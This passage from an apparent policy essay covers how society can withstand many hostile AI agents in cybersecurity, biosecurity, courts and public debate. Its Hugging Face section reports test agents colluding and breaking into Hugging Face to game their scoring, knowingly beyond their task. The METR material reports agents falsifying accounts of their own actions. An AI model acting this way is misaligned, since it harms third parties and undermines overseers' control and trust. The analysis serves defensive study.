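Murphy and Stone call organisations that install security updates late "trailing-edge". These organisations run old software, have few security staff and treat security as one priority among many. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication (a second check at login), and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

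Attackers can learn from a published repair that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. So when defenders get better at finding flaws, anyone slow to install the repairs can become less safe. In the example with 100 flaws, when both sides search only a little, an attacker has ten ways into a clinic that never installs repairs. Once defenders have found and published repairs for all 100 flaws, the attacker can learn of every one by reading the repairs.

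The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much damage can follow when people delay installing security updates. It locked hundreds of thousands of computers around the world and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least a third of the NHS trusts in England.

After a security warning in March 2017, the credit agency Equifax repaired most of the affected systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and copied records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had acted on neither.

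Most trailing-edge organisations have never suffered anything like this. Murphy and Stone think they have been safe mainly because attacking them wasn't profitable. Suppose breaking into a small clinic takes $5,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time and has a 5 per cent chance of bringing in a $40,000 ransom. The average return is $2,000, so the hacker leaves the clinic alone. If agents cut the cost to $200, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,800, even though the clinic's defences haven't changed. To make the attack unprofitable again, the clinic would have to cut the hacker's chance of success to below 0.5 per cent. Even that wouldn't deter an attacker who wanted to shut the clinic down rather than make money.

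Agents also let people without technical skills carry out attacks, and make it harder for investigators to recognise a group by its habits. Murphy and Stone argue that fear of provoking a government can't be relied on to restrain attackers, because a large, scattered crowd can't agree to hold back and attackers misjudge the damage they will do. The group that allegedly attacked the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021 said afterwards that it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

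### The record in 2026

Searches for flaws have grown greatly since Murphy and Stone published their warning in August 2025. Developers and researchers register the flaws they find in a public list called CVE. On 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for the year, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026) on the German news site KIberblick. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. But more organisations are now allowed to add entries, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock, so part of the rise is only better record-keeping.

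Attackers have used few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4 per cent of the number published, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. The share was still about 1.4 per cent in November. The Next Web reported that the number of exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent from the previous six months, while the number published rose by 45 per cent. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could trace to AI tools.

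These figures suggest that attackers don't exploit every newly discovered flaw. They are a much weaker test of Murphy and Stone's prediction, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one clinic or 10,000. Attackers also may not have had time to exploit the newest flaws. Among exploited flaws, VulnCheck put the median time from publication to known exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

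The evidence on timing suggests that installing repairs is the weak point. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year, about 23 per cent of exploited flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, so defenders had at least some warning of the rest. Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a similar conclusion in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). It counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. The rise came mostly from flaws that developers had already repaired, according to a news report on the study (Greig, 2026).

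No security team can deal with 100,000 flaws at once. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritizing flaws by whether attackers are using them and how exposed and important the affected systems are, as well as by severity score. A large company can do this itself, but a school with one part-time technician probably needs someone else to do it.

### More discoveries than repairs

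Developers are also struggling to write fixes fast enough. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects (whose code anyone may read and reuse) a powerful model for finding flaws in critical software. By early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public. Since September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

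Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had to examine each of 34 published reports, and they rejected 19 because they did not describe real vulnerabilities.

VulnCheck's count makes the project look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The number of fixes has also risen. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed repairs for 629 of 5,087 flaws, about one in eight, across 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

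The 18,000 repairs in the article's title were to Anthropic's own systems. A rich company with its own AI can evidently repair thousands of flaws, while volunteers who maintain software for everyone else fall behind. Early access to powerful models therefore gives defenders a useful lead only if somebody pays for fixing flaws as well as finding them.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time developers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to find the flaw themselves while users are unprotected. But a volunteer developer with hundreds of reports may miss the deadline, and then anyone can read about a flaw that has no fix.

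Updates can also cause damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A company can limit such accidents by trying each update on 1 per cent of its customers' machines for a day, but this leaves the other 99 per cent without the update's protection for another day.

### Flaws in the mathematics

Encryption is the component that computer systems share most widely. If an encryption method fails, every bank, hospital and phone that uses it becomes vulnerable at the same time, and a thief who has kept old encrypted files may be able to read them.

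Quantum computers would break much of today's encryption if engineers could build large enough ones. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published two standards meant to withstand them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so one mathematical discovery could weaken both standards.

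In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another method meant to resist quantum computers, which NIST was still considering. Their attack on its weakest version took about an hour on an ordinary computer. AI that is good at mathematics may make such discoveries more common. That helps defenders if cryptographers find the flaws before attackers do and before many people rely on the method, as happened with SIKE.

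Replacing encryption already in use takes much longer than installing an ordinary update, so an organisation that is slow to install updates will be especially slow to replace its encryption. It would help to build systems that let their owners change the encryption method without replacing the whole system.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The message board mentioned earlier, where OpenAI agents shared exploits, was part of the best-documented attack so far by a large group of agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and it intended each one to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About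 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to learn how the test was scored, mostly so that they could fool the scoring program.

No person had told the agents to attack the company, so counting people with bad intentions would not have predicted the attack. The agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in.

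They also divided up the work. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed parts of their assignments on. Some agents looked for others that had little of their budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would teach the group something. A lone agent could not have run some of these experiments, because it could not have used the result.

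When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds dropped other projects to use it. So 700 agents working together can share a discovery that 700 independent attackers would each have to make alone. But the agents also argued and interfered with one another's work, and they had found no general method of fooling the scoring program by the end of the period METR studied. METR could not determine how much the cooperation had helped them.

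Hugging Face relied on AI to respond to a break-in in which intruders moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI system that sorts security alerts first drew attention to the intrusion. The company then used its own agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

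The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company. It now advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an attack. A ban on capable open-weight models would have prevented the switch, and the company would have needed commercial developers to give verified defenders less restricted access.

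The investigators at METR also had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI services in six days. Agents had falsified accounts of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, though the cases it saw were small tests. Defenders therefore need records that the agents they are watching cannot alter.

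Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, and it found no tampering with its public models or data. That is encouraging, but the company has engineers who could set up their own AI during an emergency. A town hospital would probably need a specialist to do that. The agents were also looking for information about a test, and an attacker trying to destroy data could have done much more harm in one weekend.

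### What a defensible system needs

Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, argue that absolute security is neither achievable nor affordable. They would design systems that keep essential functions running during an attack and recover quickly. Buterin's hope for flawless code is compatible with this approach if developers verify a small core and expect everything else to fail occasionally.

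The core should include the parts that other defences rely on, such as the operating system's kernel, the encryption, the login system and the program that installs updates. Each should be small enough for a proof to cover, and developers would have to redo the relevant proofs whenever they change the code. The update program needs special care because anyone who takes control of it can reach every machine it serves.

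Updates should install automatically unless somebody has a good reason to stop them. To avoid accidents like CrowdStrike's, suppliers should release updates in stages and make them easy to reverse. Organisations also need an up-to-date list of their machines and programs so that they don't miss an update, as Equifax did with an application it had forgotten. They should replace equipment that is too old to update, or disconnect it from the network.

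A hospital should isolate its drug pumps and ventilators well enough that they keep working when the staff disconnect everything else. Otherwise, the staff will hesitate to shut down an infected network, which gives the attack more time to spread.

Backups should include a copy that attackers can't reach through the network, and staff should regularly practise restoring from it, because an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete. In the earlier example, twelve hospitals shared one emergency team, and the last of them waited 33 weeks for help. If each could restore its own systems in three days, the disruption from an attack on all twelve in the same week would last little longer than from an attack on one. Backups can't undo data theft, such as the theft of 148 million people's records from Equifax.

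Using several suppliers keeps one failure from reaching everyone. If 100 hospitals all buy from one supplier that has a 1 per cent chance each year of a disastrous flaw, all 100 will fail together once a century on average. If they divide themselves equally among four such suppliers whose failures are independent, the chance that at least 25 hospitals fail in a given year rises to 3.9 per cent, but the chance that all 100 fail falls to one in 100 million. The average number of hospital failures is the same, but a country that could not rebuild 100 hospitals at once is much better off with four suppliers.

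This conflicts with Barak's hope that protecting many different systems may partly mean protecting and updating a common layer of AI. A common layer would be easier to maintain, which small organisations need, but a flaw in it would affect all of them. Buying from different companies is not enough either, because their products can share a faulty component and fail on the same day. Equifax's flaw, for example, was in Apache Struts, an open-source component that many companies build into their own products.

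## Can a society withstand biological attacks from many sources?

People are harder to protect and restore than computers. A hospital can rebuild a ruined computer from a backup, but it can't revive a patient who has died. A developer can send the same repair to a million computers overnight, whereas somebody has to invent a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and inject it into one person at a time, and some people will refuse it.

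Biology also undermines the first premise in the case for many rivals, that an actor's resources limit the harm it can do. A gang that wants to rob twice as many people has to run roughly twice as many agents, but a contagious disease spreads without further effort from whoever released it. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to three new cases in the first round, nine in the second, and 59,049 in the tenth. If enough people try, a single success could push a society's losses past its limit.

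### What still stops most attackers

Cyberattacks happen every day, while biological attacks are very rare. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak points to the physical difficulty of secretly obtaining materials, making a weapon and distributing it. But he thinks lack of knowledge holds back biological attackers more than it holds back people who want chemical or nuclear weapons. AI can supply knowledge, so much of the danger depends on whether it can also make up for a lack of laboratory skill.

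*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that stand in for making a virus. About half could use leading AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, but the people with AI tended to get further. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

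AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. The study had only 57 novices. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so people who learn to use them better could gain more.

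In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the records of the laboratory trial for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and cast doubt on the conclusion these two results might suggest, that AI can teach biology but not laboratory work. The AI had often given wrong advice about a step that needed no manual skill. Only 29 of the 77 people with AI began the hands-on part of that task with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial may understate how much current models would help. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on attackers' inexperience. However, the trial gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to set up in secret.

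Attackers also differ in how much they gain from AI. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that people working alone still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can pool their skills and insiders can get around checks. States gain proportionally least because they are already so capable, but even a small gain by a state could matter. Trained people are therefore a concern as well as novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using its Claude models for worrying biological research, though this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was planning an attack.

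Bengio and colleagues report that one AI model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. They are still very unsure how much AI raises the real risk, partly because laws and treaties restrict the experiments that could settle the question. In their chapter on biological risks, they do not say whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Barak, who is also unsure, expects open-weight models to keep improving, so he treats limits on what AI will answer as a way to gain time for other defences.

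### Screening DNA orders

No single defence would stop every attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. The analysis suggests that controls on information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to rely on deterrence against another state's weapons programme.

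One of the earliest points where defenders can intervene is the purchase of synthetic DNA, which laboratories use for work ranging from basic research to gene therapy. Suppliers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a real researcher with a good reason for the purchase.

Screening is far from universal. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The United States issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must screen orders,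 verify customers and report suspicious requests. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't bind privately funded buyers, though bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to them.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said screening was necessary but only one measure among many, because it doesn't cover every way of altering an organism.

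Screening DNA orders is cheap. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that free tools can already check sequences. Checking customers costs more, but one study found that AI cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. British researchers estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent.

In IFP's model, screening achieves almost nothing until more than 50 or 60 per cent of suppliers do it. IFP wants more than 80 per cent to screen, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. Even then, if attackers chose suppliers at random, screening would catch only about 72 per cent of dangerous orders (0.8 × 0.9). IFP therefore also relies on deterrence, which works best when attackers can't tell who screens. It compares this to hidden tracking devices in cars. Car theft fell sharply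 in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid.

That comparison holds only partly for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who don't mind being punished. Even they presumably want to avoid arrest before they finish, so a report to the police can still stop them.

### Finding an outbreak early

If an attack gets past these controls, defenders need to detect it. Ordinary PCR tests check for genetic sequences that scientists already know. Broader sequencing reads much of the genetic material in a sample of sewage, air or a patient's mucus, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for.

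If infections double every three days, a system that raises the alarm when one person in 1,000 has caught the disease, rather than one in 100, gives about ten days' more warning. The extra time is valuable only if somebody acts on the alarm.

Many countries began testing sewage during the Covid pandemic, mostly for known viruses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that employs several of the researchers who studied novices and AI, has sequenced sewage from American cities to look for unknown ones, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has tested wastewater from arriving aircraft. Such broad sequencing is still far from routine. If each sample cost $5,000, a country that sampled 50 sites once a day would spend about $91 million a year.

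### Clean air and respirators

Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps work before anyone knows that an outbreak has begun. In a room where the air mixes well, supplying four times as much clean air cuts the amount of virus people breathe in to about a quarter. A classroom of 200 cubic metres that replaces its air 1.5 times an hour gets 300 cubic metres of clean air an hour. Two large portable filters could add the 900 cubic metres an hour needed to quadruple that, for perhaps $600 plus electricity and replacement filters.

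These measures help less when two people talk face to face, because one breathes in the other's breath before it mixes with the rest of the air. They also don't protect a family at home if only schools and offices install them. In 2023, ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but it is voluntary, and most building codes were written to address comfort and smells.

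Respirators protect people wherever they go, even against diseases nobody has identified yet. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted N95 mask cuts the particles its wearer inhales about tenfold. Disposable masks cost around a dollar each and reusable ones about $30, so a country could give reusable masks to ten million nurses, power workers and lorry drivers for $300 million. But it has to buy them in advance. In early 2020, the American stockpile held only about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks officials expected to need in a severe pandemic. People also have to know when to put them on, which is another reason to detect outbreaks early.

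### Rapid vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. No vaccine for a new disease had ever been developed so quickly, yet IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants vaccines to be ready for use within 100 days of a new threat being identified. But in August 2025 the US health department said it would wind down almost $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been fastest to develop.

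Manufacturing vaccines for everyone is expensive too. The United States paid $19.50 a dose for its first order of the Pfizer vaccine. At that price, two doses for eight billion people would cost about $310 billion.

### Eighteenfold, or less than threefold

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks once the actual average falls below 1. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, a common estimate of R₀ is 12 to 18.

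In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin suggests that better air quality could cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people, who would then quarantine, could cut it by 3, and strengthening the immune defences of the airways could cut it by 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Measles with an R₀ of 15 would then spread to only 0.83 people per case and die out even without vaccination. With an R₀ of 18, it would spread to one person per case, the threshold below which it dies out.

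Buterin offers these factors as rough guesses, and he thinks better ones are possible. The quarantine figure depends on people being able to afford to stay at home. If that figure were 1.5 instead of 3, the total would be 9, and measles with an R₀ of 15 would keep spreading.

The estimate also assumes that everyone has all three defences. If a measure cuts transmission by a factor of k and covers a share c of the population, the share of transmission that remains is:

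1 − c + c/k

If each measure covers half the population, better air multiplies transmission by 0.625, warnings by 0.667 and stronger immunity by 0.833. The product is 0.347, so transmission falls by a factor of only about 2.9. The table shows the effect of wider coverage on two diseases, one like measles and one about as contagious as early Covid.

| Share covered by each measure | Cut in transmission | Infections per case if R₀ is 15 | Infections per case if R₀ is 3 |
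|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.2 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 7.3 times | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 11 times | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 18 times | 0.83 | 0.17 |

To stop the measles-like disease, each measure would have to cover about 97 per cent of people.

This model assumes that people mix at random, that nobody is immune at the start, and that nobody takes more risks because they feel protected. It also assumes that each measure works equally well for everyone it covers, that it acts on only one of the two people in each possible infection, and that having one measure doesn't make a person more likely to have another. In reality, rich households and well-run offices would probably get all three measures first. If half the population had all three and the other half had none, transmission would fall by a factor of only 1.9. If the two halves never met, the disease would spread among the unprotected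 people as if no defences existed.

Even so, half-coverage could make a big difference to a less contagious disease. Suppose each case infects three others (R₀ = 3) and each round of infection takes five days. Unchecked growth would produce about 3.5 billion new cases in the 20th round, at day 100, though in practice the disease would run short of people to infect. If half-coverage cuts the number each case infects to 1.04, the 20th round brings only about two new cases for each original one. A vaccine that takes 100 days would arrive far too late for the unchecked outbreak but in good time for the slowed one.

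Buterin accepts that many of these defences may be unrealistic in the short term in today's world, and that a full biological war waged by AI would still be extremely dangerous.

### Several outbreaks at once

Outbreaks are more likely to overlap when there are more attackers. If serious outbreaks begin independently, once a decade on average, and a country needs a year to deal with each, there is about a 10 per cent chance that another will begin before it has finished with the first. If they begin once a year on average, the chance is 63 per cent. Dealing with each outbreak in 100 days instead of a year would reduce that chance to 24 per cent.

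Overlapping outbreaks draw on the same beds, staff and factories. If a region has 1,000 intensive-care beds and each disease puts 600 people in intensive care at its peak, the hospitals can cope with one disease, but two peaking at the same time would leave 200 patients without a bed, and three would leave 800. Doctors and nurses who are ill with one disease can't treat people with another. If the region's factories need four months to make enough vaccine for everyone against one disease, they need a year for three. Laboratories must also develop a separate test for each disease, and a patient with a fever may need all of them.

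Air filters and respirators that reduce the spread of one airborne disease also work against others at no extra cost. A laboratory can also test one sewage sample for several new viruses. Bengio and colleagues also mention antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, though any drug can run out if too many people need it.

A country that expects many attackers therefore has more reason to invest in defences that work against whole classes of disease, such as air filters. But air filters do nothing against diseases that spread through food, water or insect bites. For those, the country would still need laboratories, spare hospital beds and vaccine factories. 王 reports that Gronvall wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

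## Can courts, agencies and public debate withstand floods of hostile agents?

A country that wants sick people to stay at home may have to pay them, so some office must handle their claims quickly and tell real ones from false ones. The country also needs people to believe official warnings. Attackers can interfere with both just by sending more claims, complaints and messages than the institutions can handle, without making a virus or breaking into a computer.

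### Effort as a filter

Many institutions let anyone apply, complain or comment, and count on the effort involved to keep the numbers down. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, gives the example of the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which temporarily stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many people sent it stories written by AI. It had never needed to limit submissions before, because writing a story took days.

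Effort was always an unfair filter, because it kept out people with little time, schooling or English as well as people with bad intentions, while the rich could hire a writer. Schneier and Sanders are glad that AI now offers everyone help with writing, but they object when a lobbyist uses it to pass off one opinion as thousands.

According to DSHR's Blog (2026), a flood works when it costs the attacker less to use up the victim's resources than it costs the victim to supply them. The gap can be very large when the law requires an institution to respond. In the United States, Regulation E requires banks to investigate when a customer reports an error in an electronic payment. An exchange quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #156 Part 2* puts the bank's cost at about $200 per complaint. If an agent could write complaints for ten cents each, an attacker who spent $100 would cost the bank $200,000. Mowshowitz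 expects banks to use their own AI to reduce that cost.

### A queue that never ends

Imagine a benefits office that can decide 100 applications each working day. Applications arrive at random and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from application to decision, in days, is:

1 / (applications the office can decide per day − applications that arrive per day)

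The average wait is a tenth of a day with 90 applications a day, one day with 99, and ten days with 99.9. At 100 or more, the queue has no stable length, so the formula no longer applies.

An office that can process 100 applications a day can keep up with 90 honest ones. If fraudsters' agents add 30 false ones a day, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After a working year of 250 days, 5,000 applications are waiting and a new applicant faces a delay of 50 working days. After two years the delay is 100 working days. Honest applicants face these delays even if officials catch every false application, so someone who only wants to disrupt the office doesn't need any to be approved. If the agents stop after one year, the office can process only ten applications a day from the backlog, and needs two more years to clear it.

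### Floods in 2025 and 2026

American federal courts can't turn lawsuits away, and only Congress can give them more permanent judges. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that, excluding prisoners' cases, civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. The increase came almost entirely from more people suing without a lawyer. By mid-2025, such cases were adding 158 per cent more entries to a court's records in their first six months than before AI.

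The courts have kept up so far, since the share of these cases that finish within six months has hardly changed. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in filings. But the share of sampled complaints containing AI-written text grew from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026, and the rise was largest in the kinds of case where writing the complaint is most of the work.

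Few of the people filing AI-written lawsuits seem to be attackers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that complaints with signs of AI writing came disproportionately from first-time filers. Courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of these complaints and 53.6 per cent of others. In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026), a federal judge in Colorado says she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those people write themselves because she can follow the argument, even though some cite invented cases. Courts facing more lawsuits of this kind need more judges and clerks rather than better policing.

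Deception is a clearer problem in public consultations. In June 2025 Southern California's air-quality board was about to vote on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff expected the fees to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. More than 20,000 emails opposing the plan arrived through a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The board's proposals usually attract fewer than ten comments. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the message sent in their name.

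The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five. Insiders believed the emails had influenced the vote, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and almost 40 local governments opposed the plan. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many of the emails were forged.

Programmes that collect reports of software flaws are another target, because they pay for good ones. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting reports on its open-source products under its reward programme in October 2026, after invalid AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers. The curl project had ended its own rewards in January. Before that, according to LWN, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four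 reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. A flood of bad reports can therefore lead projects to withdraw the rewards that attracted good ones.

Fraudsters flood institutions for money too. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that California's community colleges had received about 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to about 223,000 suspected fake enrolments. The thieves, some of whom used chatbots to pose as students online, stole at least $11.1 million in financial aid. That is only about $50 per suspected fake enrolment, but the fake students also filled classes that real students were trying to take.

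Other frauds need only one convincing impersonation. In early 2025, callers using what seemed to be a cloned voice of Italy's defence minister asked wealthy Italians for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which the police later traced and froze.

### Loopholes without a villain

Agents can also exploit an institution's rules without lying to anyone. In *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (2026), Schneier defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither expected nor wanted. By that definition, tax loopholes and gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party) are both hacks. Schneier expects AI to find many more hacks in tax law, finance and politics, as it already does in software.

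Somebody might give an AI the world's tax codes and tell it to look for profitable gaps. Schneier is more worried about an AI that finds a hack while doing an ordinary job, because its owner might never know. People leave most of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to tell the friend not to snatch a stranger's cup. An AI may miss such unstated limits. When one researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, it learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back to detect the bumps.

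Volkswagen's engineers programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. In an earlier essay, Schneier pointed out that an AI told to maximise an engine's performance and pass the test might find the same trick without anyone intending to cheat. Investigators would then have no emails to find that showed intent.

Most of Schneier's examples of AI hacking come from games, simulations and software, so they are weak evidence about how many profitable gaps remain in tax law after generations of accountants have searched it. A legal loophole also differs from a software flaw because a judge can refuse to honour it. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court rejected a tax scheme that followed the letter of the law but had no business purpose. But a legislature may take years to close a loophole, while a software company can repair a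 flaw in a day, and people who profit from the loophole can spend some of the money lobbying to keep it.

Something like this has already happened in Vermont's federal court. A popular Reddit post explained how to sue the US immigration service over a delayed application. It advised readers to draft the papers with Microsoft's AI, pay a lawyer $150 to polish them, and file in Vermont, which had a reputation for speed. Kim reports that lawsuits there by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in 2024. Everyone followed the rules, and many had probably waited a long time for a decision, but the system's designers hadn't planned for one small court to handle complaints from across the country.

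Legislators could have AI search a bill for loopholes before they vote on it, as developers search code for flaws before release. That would help with accidental loopholes, but not with ones a legislator put there on purpose.

### Influence campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI described Russian and Iranian campaigns that had used ChatGPT, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they worked for. They used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media, the part of the campaign that agents could most easily multiply, drew little attention.

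The operators did best where they borrowed credibility from a research centre or a news outlet. This suggests that easily produced text isn't enough to attract an audience. But OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, and the most successful campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

Hostile agents might sway people with better arguments, even though they cannot do so with more text. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman in general. Researchers have since measured effects that are large by the standards of politics but fall far short of controlling what people think. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 election. The chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point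 scale, about four times the effect of typical political advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland the effects were around ten points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when told which technique to use. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

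These people had agreed to take part, and most voters would not sit through a political conversation with a stranger's chatbot. Even so, a small effect could decide a close election. If 2 per cent of six million voters talked to such an agent, and 2 per cent of those changed their vote, 2,400 votes would change. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The other side could use agents as well, so the net effect would depend largely on whether both sides had similar access to voters.

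An attacker may not need to persuade the public. The emails to the air-quality board were meant to change what a dozen officials thought the public believed, which is probably easier than changing what millions of people believe.

### Fees and deposits

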